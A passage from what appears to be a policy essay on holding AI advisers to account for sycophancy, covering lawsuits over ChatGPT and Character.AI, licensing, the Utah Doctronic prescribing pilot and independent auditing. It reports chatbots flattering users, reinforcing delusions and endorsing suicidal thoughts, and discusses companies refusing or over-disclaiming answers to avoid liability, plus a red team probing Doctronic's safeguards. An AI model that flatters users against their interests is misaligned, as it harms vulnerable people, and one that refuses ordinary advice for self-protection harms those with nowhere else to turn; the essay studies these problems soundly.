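The user's request also makes the company look less blameworthy. A court may reduce an award because the user pressed for the answer or ignored a warning. But an adviser is supposed to know better, and a doctor who prescribes a dangerous dose can't escape liability simply by saying that the patient asked for it. Having liked the answer may even help the user's case, because people who mistake flattery for objective advice evidently don't expect the bias. In a case over the GPT-4o update of April 2025, a claimant could also show that a less sycophantic design was practical, because OpenAI had been using one until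 the update.

The cases that reach court tend to involve the most extreme agreement. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a man with bipolar disorder who says ChatGPT drove him deeper into delusions he had shared with it. His illness weakens any argument that he freely chose to be flattered, but OpenAI could also point to it as another possible cause of the harm.

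Sometimes the person harmed never used the chatbot. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself in 2025, and both estates have sued OpenAI. According to Courthouse News, the estates allege that ChatGPT confirmed his belief that he was the target of conspiracies and a warrior with a divine purpose.

### The suits and the settlements

In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case before trial, and the court dismissed it, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The companies also agreed in principle to settle several other families' suits (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026). A settlement can compensate a family and frighten other companies, but developers can't learn from it how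 much flattery makes a chatbot defective.

The legal scholar Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warned that early wins like Garcia's may give plaintiffs "false hope". He also thought plaintiffs' lawyers might overwhelm the AI industry. The settlements leave both possibilities open.

In February 2026 a California judge grouped 12 suits against OpenAI under one court, without deciding whether ChatGPT was defective. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents many of the families, announced three more suits in October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

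State governments have taken a different route, which avoids some of the difficulty of proving causation. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight state attorneys general filed coordinated suits against the company on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the main charge is that the company made unfounded claims of safety. The states' examples of harm include dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice, and they cite sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users to keep them engaged. A state that sues over misleading claims generally doesn't have to prove that a particular answer harmed a particular person. The SEC's case against Schwab also rested on what the company had told its clients. But a company can respond to such a suit by promising less, without improving its advice.

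### Statutes and bills

California has passed two relevant laws, both in force since January 2026, though neither forbids flattery. AB 316 stops a company from defending itself by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. SB 243 requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for dealing with suicidal users, and lets people injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000.

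US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let users sue the makers in federal court over defective designs and inadequate warnings. That would settle whether a chatbot is a product, but users would still have to prove that the chatbot caused the harm. Another group of senators wants civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced AI, though Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* suggests they have cyberattacks in mind more than bad advice.

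The European Union has gone further with its revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. People can claim for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant's case is likely to be right. A company can't use its terms of service to exclude this liability.

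The directive has two gaps that matter for advice. It does not cover purely financial losses, so it would not help the woman with the technology fund, and under its preamble, information is not a product. The EU's highest court ruled similarly in 2021, in a case about an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a skin reaction, but the court held that bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. AI companies will probably cite that case. Claimants can reply that a chatbot's readiness to agree is part of its design, unlike a columnist's slip.

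### Would companies respond defensively?

When a doctor orders a scan to guard against a lawsuit, the patient is usually pleased. A chatbot can't order a scan, so its defensive options are to add a disclaimer, send the user to a professional or refuse to answer, all of which users tend to find annoying. For an AI company, as for an auditor, avoiding liability therefore conflicts with pleasing the customer.

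The wish to please seems to have been stronger than the fear of liability, at least until 2025. Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 medical questions to successive language models. The share of answers with a medical disclaimer fell from 26% among models from 2022 to about 1% among those from 2025. The fall shows that companies did not respond to legal risk by attaching a warning to every answer. It does not prove that they became careless, because better answers may need fewer disclaimers. Most of the lawsuits came later, and may have changed companies' minds.

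Disclaimers can protect a company from liability. In Walters v. OpenAI, a case listed in *How US Courts Are Shaping the Legal Framework for AI*, a radio host sued after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because ChatGPT had warned that it could be wrong. But the journalist had not believed the answer, so the case differs from one in which a user trusts a chatbot with their health.

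A disclaimer on every answer does little for users, because it doesn't help them tell good answers from bad ones. Companies can also put their warnings where few people will see them. OpenAI's usage policy of October 2025 ruled out tailored legal or medical advice without a licensed professional's involvement, but the company said that ChatGPT's behaviour had not changed. Such a policy may help a company in court without improving the answers its AI gives.

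Referrals are more useful when they depend on what the user has said. A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's health advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lungs' arteries (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). In such a case, it is good advice to say "Your symptoms could mean a blood clot, so go to hospital now", whereas "I'm not a doctor" mostly protects the company. The same goes for legal questions. *(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But...* (Cheong et al., 2024) consulted 20 legal experts, who generally wanted chatbots to help people work out what to ask and which facts matter, not to predict how their case would end.

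Refusing to answer is safest for the company, because people rarely sue over advice they did not get. Suppose a chatbot's answers to a certain kind of health question prevent 1,000 serious injuries a year and cause 50. If the company pays $1 million for each injury it causes and receives nothing for those it prevents, answering costs it $50 million a year. The company might therefore refuse such questions, and the public would suffer 950 more injuries a year.

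That harm would fall mainly on people with nobody else to ask. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans got no legal help, or not enough, for 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. Being told to consult a lawyer is little use to a tenant who can't afford one and has to be in court on Monday. As with costly financial advice, the harm an imperfect chatbot does depends on what its users would have done without it. Courts could reduce the incentive to refuse by judging a chatbot's answers against the advice its users could realistically have got elsewhere, but a family whose daughter died after following bad advice would find that standard hard to accept.

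### Why AI companies may respond better than doctors

A legally liable AI company would pay for the same mistake across all its users. Suppose a flaw seriously injures one user in ten million each week. With 500 million weekly users, it would injure 50 people a week, or 2,600 a year. If only one in 50 makes a claim, as with negligent medical injuries, the company would face 52 claims a year. If each claim cost $1 million, fixing the flaw would save $52 million a year. A doctor who saw 100 patients a week and made the same mistake equally often would injure someone about once in 1,900 years, and so would have no reason to notice it.

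Like a hospital, an AI company can learn from patterns in the claims against it. But because it can change every conversation at once, a company worried about lawsuits could withdraw a whole kind of advice from everyone who uses its chatbot, whereas a patient whose doctor is too cautious can try another. The company will also see patterns only in harms that lead to claims, and flattery seldom leads to one.

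Proof is also easier because a chatbot conversation leaves a full transcript, whereas a patient often has only a doctor's brief notes and their own memory of the visit. In a suit over the suicide of 23-year-old Zane Shamblin, the complaint quotes from months of his conversations with ChatGPT (McGuireWoods, 2025). Courts can also obtain other people's conversations. After a woman said that ChatGPT was contributing to her ex-boyfriend's threats against her, a California judge ordered OpenAI to give her lawyers his chat logs (Bloomberg Government, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*).

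Transcripts could even help prove causation. If the company has kept its old models, an expert can give the same conversation to an earlier version a thousand times and count how often it would have warned the user. The test can't show whether the user would have listened, and the transcript may show them rejecting several warnings before they got the answer they wanted. Companies could make this evidence harder to get by storing fewer conversations, which many users would welcome for privacy reasons.

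## Do licences secure candid advice, and could an AI adviser hold one?

Few people sue over flattering advice, but a licensing board can punish an adviser for breaking the profession's rules even if no client has been harmed. It can also keep untrained advisers out of the market. Licensing has made some services safer, but there is little evidence that boards punish advisers for a lack of candour. An AI system could take an entry test much as a person does, but the threat of losing a licence could deter only the company behind it.

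Before practising, a lawyer in most American states must study law, pass an examination and satisfy a check of their character. Afterwards they must follow a code of conduct, and a disciplinary body can reprimand them, suspend them or take the licence away. The threat is strong because a licence is worth so much. Suppose a lawyer with 20 years left to work earns $100,000 a year more than they could without one. Ignoring interest, the licence is worth $2 million to them. If flattering a client would bring in an extra $10,000, a lawyer who cared only about money would still refuse if the chance of losing the licence for it were above

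$10,000 / $2,000,000 = 0.5%

A disciplinary body therefore doesn't need to catch many flatterers, but it does need to catch some.

### The lawyers' rule on candour

The American Bar Association writes model rules that states can adopt as binding codes. Under Rule 2.1, which dates from 1983, a lawyer "shall exercise independent professional judgment and render candid advice". Michels (2010), in *Lawyer Independence*, counted 44 states that had adopted it word for word.

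Fucile (2025), in *RPC 2.1*, explains that under the rule lawyers may try to keep up a client's morale and put bad news as gently as honesty permits, but may not withhold it because of "the prospect that the advice will be unpalatable to the client". They must sometimes give advice before the client asks, for instance when the client is planning something likely to have serious legal consequences. The client still chooses their own aims and decides whether to settle a case or plead guilty.

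Lawyers who break the rule seldom attract disciplinary attention, according to Fucile, a former chair of the Washington State Bar's ethics committee, who writes that Washington's cases under it mostly concern conflicts of interest. By 2010, Michels could find fewer than 40 reported decisions in all American courts that cited its requirement of independence and candour. That is fewer than two a year since 1983, and many of them mentioned the rule only in passing. Reported decisions leave out private discipline, so the true number of cases is probably higher. In one clear example that Fucile gives, Indiana disciplined a lawyer in 1990 for telling a client what he wanted to hear, even though the lawyer knew it was inaccurate.

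Michels suggests that cases are scarce because clients whose lawyers went along with their wishes have little reason to complain, and those harmed by bad advice would rather sue for malpractice and get some money.

Michels thinks the real purpose of Rule 2.1 is to protect people other than the client. Following the legal philosopher David Luban, he argues that society lets clients confide in lawyers partly because lawyers will then talk them out of breaking the law. Suppose a company wants to sell property investments, and its previous law firm and its auditor have both just resigned. Its new lawyer suspects fraud but asks no questions. The rules are usually read as forbidding lawyers to help with what they know to be fraud, so this lawyer is safer not knowing. Michels would interpret Rule 2.1 to require the lawyer to ask, and would let investors who lost money bring a complaint. Those investors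 would have a strong incentive to complain, but the rule would still do little for a client who received flattering advice that harmed nobody else.

### Do licences improve the service?

Some of the best evidence that licences protect clients comes from childbirth. American states and cities began requiring licences for midwives at different times between 1900 and 1940, and *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) compares places with and without the requirement. Licensing reduced maternal deaths by 7 to 8% and may have modestly reduced infant deaths. At a rate of 700 maternal deaths per 100,000 births, that would be about 50 fewer deaths. This is evidence that licensing can raise competence, but it doesn't show that licensing makes advice more candid, because a skilled midwife can still tell a mother what she wants to hear.

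One study of American financial advisers comes closer to the question of honesty. In *Can Ethics Be Taught?* (2020), Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter studied a 2010 change to an adviser examination that replaced some questions on rules and ethics with technical ones. Among advisers who worked for the same employer in the same place and year, those who had passed the earlier version were about a quarter less likely to commit misconduct. The researchers think the examination changed what advisers considered acceptable, as well as which rules they knew.

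Discipline looks weaker than the entry test. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) examined the records of American advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, and they were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Roughly half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those found another in the industry within a year, often at firms where misconduct was already common, so being fired need not end the career of an adviser who keeps the right to practise. Both studies also rely on recorded misconduct, such as complaints that ended in a payment, so they miss advisers who quietly agree with contented clients.

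Critics of licensing say it mainly protects existing licence holders. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (2020), by Farronato and colleagues, examined an online marketplace for home improvements. Stricter licensing was associated with less competition and higher prices, but customers were no more satisfied. Customers also paid more attention to reviews than to licences. But customer satisfaction is a poor measure of quality for credence goods, such as the wiring behind a wall, because customers can't easily judge them even after buying.

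Licensing rules for midwives can restrict families' choice or widen it. *Midwifery Licensing*, by Hall and Horwitz, argues that state laws against midwives practising independently raise costs, reduce access to care and may make births less safe. But Kiser, using American birth records from 1989 to 2021, found that home births rose by 20 to 30% when states licensed midwives who were not nurses, with little sign of any effect on the health of mothers or babies. Licensing tends to reduce supply when anyone could previously do the work, but to increase it when it replaces a ban.

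### Treating an AI system like a professional

*Governing A.I.'s Professional Advice* argues that lawmakers should apply the professions' existing rules to AI before inventing new ones, because the client still knows too little to judge the advice. If a licensed professional supervises the system, that person's licence may be enough, provided they understand the technology well enough to do so. Haupt thinks a system that advises people on its own should need its own licence. She would leave this mainly to the states, which already license the professions.

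She saw that discipline would be harder to transfer to AI, since the threat of it doesn't make software more careful, as it does a doctor. She would put the duties on the professionals who use AI. For lawyers, this could revive Rule 2.1, because some commentators think a lawyer who passes on an AI system's answer without checking it has failed to exercise independent judgement.

Few AI systems gave professional advice without supervision in 2019, but by 2025 lawmakers and doctors were discussing how to permit them to do so. The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in Congress in January 2025, would let an AI system prescribe drugs if the state allowed it and the federal drug regulator had authorised the system. Later that year, in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, Bressman and colleagues proposed licensing clinical AI much as doctors are licensed.

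In January 2026, Utah began a trial of an AI system made by the company Doctronic. The system may renew prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as diabetes, high blood pressure and depression, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Doctors must review its decisions for the first 250 patients. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the system can't start a patient on a new drug, change a treatment or renew controlled drugs.

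Doctronic's system does not have a licence. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* reports that the state instead agreed not to enforce its laws on unprofessional conduct against Doctronic as long as the company kept to a contract with safety and privacy terms. The arrangement still resembles a young doctor's training, with a narrow range of tasks and close supervision that relaxes over time.

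The early results are encouraging but limited. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and that doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. So out of every 100 requests, the system would have renewed six or seven that the doctors would not have. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, though the state has begun an independent review. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but it did not yet have good evidence of benefits.

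Agreement with doctors on ordinary requests is a weak test of candour. Patients who request a renewal want it approved, so it matters more how the system responds when someone argues with a refusal or hides a side effect to avoid one. An outside team that tried to trick the system found weaknesses, though the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. In its May *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the office considered whether the pilot should require access to patients' existing health records. Such access would make the system rely less on what patients choose to tell it.

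The doctors and other clinicians who oversee medical licensing in Utah say the state's AI prescribing pilot blindsided them, according to Medical Economics' *Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?* (2026). ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations* mentions a letter the state's Medical Licensing Board sent to the AI office in April. Board members know what can go wrong when a doctor renews a prescription carelessly, but doctors also have an interest in who else may prescribe.

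### States that forbid AI advice

Other states have restricted AI in the professions. In August 2025 Illinois barred companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides it. Therapists there may use AI for administrative work, but may not let it make treatment decisions or conduct therapy. Nevada passed a similar law the same year. A narrower California law, in force since January 2026, forbids AI systems to suggest that their advice comes from a licensed health professional when it does not. In Arrow's terms, the Illinois law is licensing, because it reserves the work for people with a licence, while the California law is closer to certification, because it protects only the title.

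Neither approach deals directly with flattery. A chatbot in California can truthfully say that it is not a doctor and then tell a patient that stopping their medicine sounds like a good idea.

States also forbid people to practise law without a licence. They usually let unlicensed people give general information, such as how long a tenant has to answer an eviction notice, but not advice on what a particular tenant should argue. Chatbots readily give both. When the Federal Trade Commission acted against DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", it relied on consumer protection law rather than licensing rules. It objected that the company had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. An order made final in 2025 required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and warn past subscribers about the service's limits.

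### How free speech limits the rules

American governments can't regulate advice as freely as they regulate surgery, because advice is speech. If a law restricts speech because of its content, the government usually has to prove that the law is narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest, and few laws pass that test. Courts are even more hostile to a law that allows one opinion on a subject and forbids another.

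On 31 March 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court applied these principles to licensed counsellors in *Chiles v. Salazar*. Colorado had barred counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, but allowed them to support minors exploring their identity or undergoing a gender transition. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor who uses only conversation, sued. The Court held, by eight votes to one, that the law as applied to her discriminated by viewpoint, and told the lower courts to review it much more strictly.

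Colorado argued that states have long regulated poor professional care. The majority replied that licensing laws traditionally set the qualifications a professional needs, not the opinions they may express. It said malpractice suits were different because a patient must prove that the professional's failure caused an injury, whereas Colorado could fine counsellors or take away their licences just for expressing a view. The majority also warned against enforcing whatever a profession currently believes. Psychiatrists once classed homosexuality as a disorder, and under Colorado's reasoning, a state could then have forbidden counsellors to affirm gay clients.

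Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson argued in dissent that states must be able to ban a treatment the medical profession considers harmful, even when the treatment consists of words. The Bloomberg Law opinion article *Conversion Therapy Ruling Radically Upends Professional Standards* predicts many more challenges to limits on what professionals may tell clients.

The ruling weakens part of Haupt's argument. She wrote that the usual ban on regulating the content of speech does not suit professional advice, because clients need it to be accurate. The Court has now refused to treat professionals' speech as a separate, less protected category. But her proposal to license AI systems in advance fits the majority's description of traditional licensing, as long as the test is about competence.

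A rule against flattery could also be neutral between viewpoints. A regulator could fail an AI adviser for always siding with whoever asked it about a quarrel, without deciding who was right. Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, wrote that a law which regulated the content of counselling without favouring a viewpoint would raise "a different and more difficult question". The Illinois ban on AI therapy may be that kind of law, since it applies whatever the chatbot says. A company challenging the ban would also have to show that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's answers, which the Florida court declined to hold at an early stage of the Character.AI case.

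### What a licence could do for an AI adviser

The entry test would be the easiest part of a licence to apply to AI, but an examination written for people would test knowledge rather than conduct. Doctors who prescribe needless antibiotics have passed their examinations, and most of them know they shouldn't prescribe them. Ethics questions may also reveal less about a machine than about a person. A system trained on users' approval could describe the lawyers' rule on candour perfectly and still praise a bad plan. The test would have to put the system in front of excited, angry and persistent clients, preferably without the system recognising the test.

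The result would also go out of date quickly. A doctor's habits rarely change overnight, but if ChatGPT had been licensed at the start of April 2025, the flattering update would have made it a different adviser by the end of the month. A regulator could require approval for every update, but this might have delayed the repair, which took OpenAI about a day. A better rule would let a company return to an approved version at any time and require approval only for new ones. The licence would also have to cover the finished product, since a bank can change a model's advice by changing the instructions it gives the model.

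A company whose chatbot has hundreds of millions of users would be hard to discipline. When a state suspends a doctor, perhaps 2,000 patients need to find another, but suspending the chatbot would cause such an outcry that a regulator might never do it, and the company would know that. Licensing each kind of advice separately would make the threat of suspension more believable. Utah, for example, could stop Doctronic from renewing prescriptions while leaving its other services available. The disciplinary record would need to follow the company from one model to the next. Otherwise the company could escape its record by retiring the model, much as financial advisers escape theirs by changing firms.

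The people who release an AI adviser can still feel shame or fear for their careers. A state could require a licensed professional to approve each new version of a medical or legal adviser, and hold that person responsible for ignoring signs of flattery. Some expert testers had doubts about OpenAI's April 2025 update, and one of them might have insisted on a delay if they had had the power to stop the release and a licence to lose, although the company would still have been paying their salary.

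Licensing would also favour large companies. If the tests cost $5 million, a company with 500 million users would pay one cent per user, and one with 100,000 users would pay $50. That could keep out small companies that want to sell blunter advice, for which there seems to be some demand. Licensing would give people more choice in Illinois, where the law now prohibits AI therapists, but less in states where anyone may offer an AI adviser.

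## Does it help to change who pays and who checks the adviser?

Fiduciary duties, lawsuits and licences threaten advisers with punishment, but clients usually still choose and pay the adviser. An adviser who needs the client's approval to earn the next fee still has a reason to please. Someone other than the client could choose, pay and check the adviser. In an experiment in India, this arrangement made pollution auditors far more honest. The same arrangement would be harder to set up for personal advice, and the companies that make AI advisers still mostly choose who tests their products.

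### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many polluting factories to hire a certified auditor, who measures their pollution three times a year and reports to the state regulator. Each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor, so an auditor who reported illegal pollution risked losing the customer. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper audit cost roughly 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind of plant. Many auditors probably skipped measurements and made up figures.

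Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to try a different system at 233 of 473 plants, chosen at random, in 2009 and 2010. At those plants they

- assigned an auditor at random, whom the plant had to use,
- paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool,
- sent independent engineers, unannounced, to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, and
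- in the second year, paid the more accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees and the others 40,000 or 35,000.

The other 240 plants continued to choose and pay their auditors. Towards the end of the study, the engineers also visited a sample of these plants, so the researchers could compare both groups' audits with independent measurements.

| | Plants that chose their auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
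|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors wrongly reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' readings for soot and dust that fell just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' readings for soot and dust that fell just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

The new system cut false passes by about 80%. Under the old system, auditors seem to have picked figures just low enough to pass, since the engineers found far fewer readings in that range. The engineers also found that 59% of the soot and dust readings were over the limit.

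Plants with assigned auditors also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the other group's, a reduction that J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts at 28%. The size of the reduction is uncertain because a few extremely dirty plants in the other group account for part of the difference. When the researchers limited the influence of the highest readings, the difference shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

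Nearly all of the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain why, since moderately dirty plants had little to fear from honest reports. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in more than 70% of cases when pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% when it was less than one and a half times the limit.

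More frequent checks alone seem to have done less. A companion report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), gives preliminary results from a second experiment, which raised government inspections from two to four a year. Inspectors caught more violations, but pollution did not clearly fall.

Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015. Software now picks each plant's auditor, and the plant pays a fixed price. J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong, reports no results for the statewide system.

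### Which part made the auditors honest?

The experiment tested all the changes together because there were too few plants to test each one separately. Some changes might not have worked alone. An auditor assigned at random could still take a bribe if nobody repeated the measurements. If plants chose their own auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in work even with some risk of a re-check.

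Some evidence suggests that the bonus mattered. Reported pollution at plants with assigned auditors rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, interrupting a steady decline. But the researchers did not randomise the timing, so something else that changed that year could have contributed.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at the plants that had not chosen them. So the new system did not work simply by attracting more honest people. This is encouraging for other kinds of advice, because it suggests that advisers who please their clients under one arrangement can be candid under another.

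### Why personal advice is harder

A plant wants to pass its pollution audit whether or not it deserves to, so the public loses little when the plant can't choose its auditor. But someone choosing a doctor or a financial adviser usually wants good advice, and may have sensible reasons to prefer one who listens well. A new adviser each year would also have to learn the client's circumstances from scratch. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for financial auditors for a similar reason.

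Pollution is also easier to check than advice. Engineers can take another sample from the same pipe ten days later, but a second financial adviser can only offer another opinion on whether a sixty-year-old should buy a technology fund. Gujarat also had a regulator that needed accurate audits, whereas often only the client has a reason to pay for accurate personal advice, and the client can't tell whether it is accurate.

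### Do second opinions help?

A client who can't have an adviser assigned can still get a second opinion. Sah and Loewenstein (2015), in *Conflicted advice and second opinions*, tested how a second opinion affects the first adviser. Volunteers advised other people on the number of filled-in dots in a large grid. The first adviser knew the answer, 301, but earned more if the client guessed too high. A second adviser had to estimate the number but earned money only if the client was accurate.

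Knowing about the second adviser made the first one less honest. Of the first advisers who knew, 78.7% inflated their figure by at least ten dots, compared with 50.5% of those who didn't. Those who knew also said they cared more about their own earnings and less about helping the client. Clients still did better with two advisers, with 48% coming within ten dots of the answer, compared with 29% of those who had only one.

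The Indian insurance agents, by contrast, gave better advice when a shopper mentioned another agent. They could lose a sale if the other agent exposed a mistake, whereas the first advisers in the dots experiment had no future business to lose and knew more than the second adviser. In later experiments, Sah and Loewenstein found that first advisers exaggerated less when the client could easily consult a second adviser who was an expert, or when they could lose future business by giving bad advice.

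Second opinions have had a modest effect in hospitals. *Mandatory second opinion to reduce rates of unnecessary caesarean sections* (Althabe, Belizan and colleagues, 2004) reports an experiment in 34 Latin American hospitals with 149,276 births. Doctors in a randomly chosen half of the hospitals had to get a second opinion before any non-emergency caesarean. The caesarean rate fell by 7.3% (95% confidence interval 0.2% to 14.5%), far short of the 25% the researchers had hoped for. Mothers were just as satisfied, and neither they nor their babies fared worse.

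*Maternity service organisational interventions that aim to reduce caesarean section* reports that the whole reduction came from unplanned operations. If planned caesareans are more often done at the mother's request, a second opinion may do little to stop doctors from pleasing patients. But many planned operations are medically necessary, so there may also have been fewer to prevent.

A second opinion is weak protection against client-pleasing if the client can keep asking advisers until one agrees. It works better if someone other than the client picks the second adviser and doesn't reveal which answer the client wants.

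An AI company could cheaply have a second model review important answers, giving it the facts the user provided but not the answer the user hoped for. However, two models trained on similar ratings may make the same mistake, and the company may feel less need to fix the first model once a second one is checking it.

### Undercover testing as routine supervision

Researchers have used undercover clients to find out how advisers behave, and regulators can also use them to change that behaviour. *The effect of a mystery shopper scheme on prescribing behavior* (Cheo, Ge and colleagues, 2020) studied 96 small private clinics in Jinan, China, where many doctors charge nothing for a visit and earn their living from the drugs they sell. The researchers told a randomly chosen half of the clinics that undercover patients would be coming. About three weeks later, people pretending to have a mild cold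 visited all the clinics.

Doctors who received the warning were less likely to prescribe, although nobody had threatened them with a penalty. But they mainly cut back on drugs other than antibiotics, so the warning had less effect on the prescriptions that help resistant bacteria spread.

Telling doctors how they did may help too. In *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback* (Schwartz, Peskin and colleagues, 2020), actors posing as patients made 217 visits to 59 doctors and nurse practitioners in New Jersey. After two visits each, the clinicians received a report and a coaching call. They did 46% of what guidelines recommended before the feedback and 56% afterwards. All were volunteers, and this result had no comparison group, so other changes may have contributed.

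The clinicians improved on only some of the subjects that patients might not want to hear about. The share who gave smokers proper advice on quitting rose from 24% to 58%. But when patients were reluctant to have cancer screening, clinicians addressed that reluctance 27% of the time before the feedback and 29% after. They also got no better at dealing with diabetic patients who were not taking their medicine.

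Several financial regulators send undercover clients to advisers. France's regulator, the AMF, has done so since 2010. Its *Mystery shopping visits to bank branches* describes the latest round, 145 visits to 11 banks between September 2025 and February 2026. Advisers asked about the client's tolerance for risk in only half the visits, and explained the fees on the investments they recommended in fewer than a third. Their questions about clients' finances and ability to bear losses were worse than in 2019 and 2022. In Singapore, by contrast, the share of recommendations that suited the client rose from 70% in 2011 to 88% in 2018–19, according to International Adviser. Neither country has a comparison group, so the testing may not explain either trend.

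Undercover visits also miss some client-pleasing. The shopper is usually a new client, but an adviser may find it hardest to contradict a client of ten years. The visits also cover only a few situations, and CGAP's *Mystery Shopping* (2022) warns that the results are indicative and can't show how all clients fare.

### Paying advisers for results

Gujarat's bonus rewarded auditors for being right. Clients could similarly pay advisers according to how things turn out, but advisers can profit from such a scheme without giving better advice.

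Suppose an adviser takes 10% of any gain and bears none of the losses. An investment that is equally likely to make or lose $30,000 makes nothing on average, but the adviser earns an average of $1,500 from it (half of 10% of $30,000), and so gains by recommending gambles. A doctor whose pay depended on patients' recovery would have a reason to turn away the sickest. Results also arrive late and depend partly on luck, so a careful adviser could go unpaid for years.

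Gujarat's bonus formula averaged the differences between the auditor's readings and the engineers' across several pollutants, so an auditor could in principle offset a reading that was too low for one pollutant with one that was too high for another. The bonus also depended on the engineers' honesty, and Duflo and colleagues warn that engineers and auditors might eventually collude.

An AI company could ask users six months later whether its advice had worked, and train on those answers instead of immediate ratings. That might help with questions that soon have a clear answer, such as whether a repair fixed a boiler. It would help less with a cold, which goes away whatever the advice was. Users who were pleased with themselves for leaving a job might still praise the chatbot that encouraged them. If only satisfied users replied, the company would again be training on approval.

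### Who checks AI advisers today?

AI developers run most of the tests on their own systems. They generally choose any outside testers and decide how much access to give them. Some testers refuse payment from developers but still depend on them for early access to new models. Britain's AI Security Institute has government funding, which removes the financial tie, but it also relies on developers' cooperation.

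In 2025, the rival companies Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models. Anthropic found some sycophancy in every model it examined from either company except OpenAI's o3. A competitor has a reason to look hard for faults, as an opposing expert does in court. But both companies took part voluntarily, and either could refuse to do it again.

The law has done little to change who picks the evaluators. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators helped assess catastrophic risks, but doesn't require them to use any. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks developers to have independent evaluators test their most capable models, with some exceptions, but the developers still choose the evaluators. The code covers severe risks, including large-scale manipulation,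 so it probably wouldn't apply to a chatbot that praises a bad pension plan.

Another California proposal, SB 813, would originally have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. Developers would then have reason to seek out the most lenient certifier, so competition between certifiers could cause the same trouble it seems to have caused among car inspectors. A regulator could prevent that by choosing each developer's certifier.

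Gujarat's other changes have possible equivalents too.

| Change in Gujarat | Equivalent for AI advisers | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | A regulator picks the evaluator from an approved list | Few organisations have the skills |
| Flat fee from a central pool | All developers pay into a fund for evaluations | Evaluators may still hope for jobs at the developers |
| Random re-checks | A second team repeats some of the tests | Experts may disagree about what good advice is |
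| Bonus for accuracy | Evaluators earn more if the second team confirms their findings | They may copy what they expect the second team to find |

The third difficulty is smaller for questions with a settled answer, such as whether antibiotics cure colds. Evaluators can also test for sycophancy without agreeing on the best advice, by varying only the user's mood and checking whether the advice changes.

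### Giving user approval less weight in training

An AI company can also change what its training rewards. It could give user approval less weight in the total score, or add a separate penalty for flattery.

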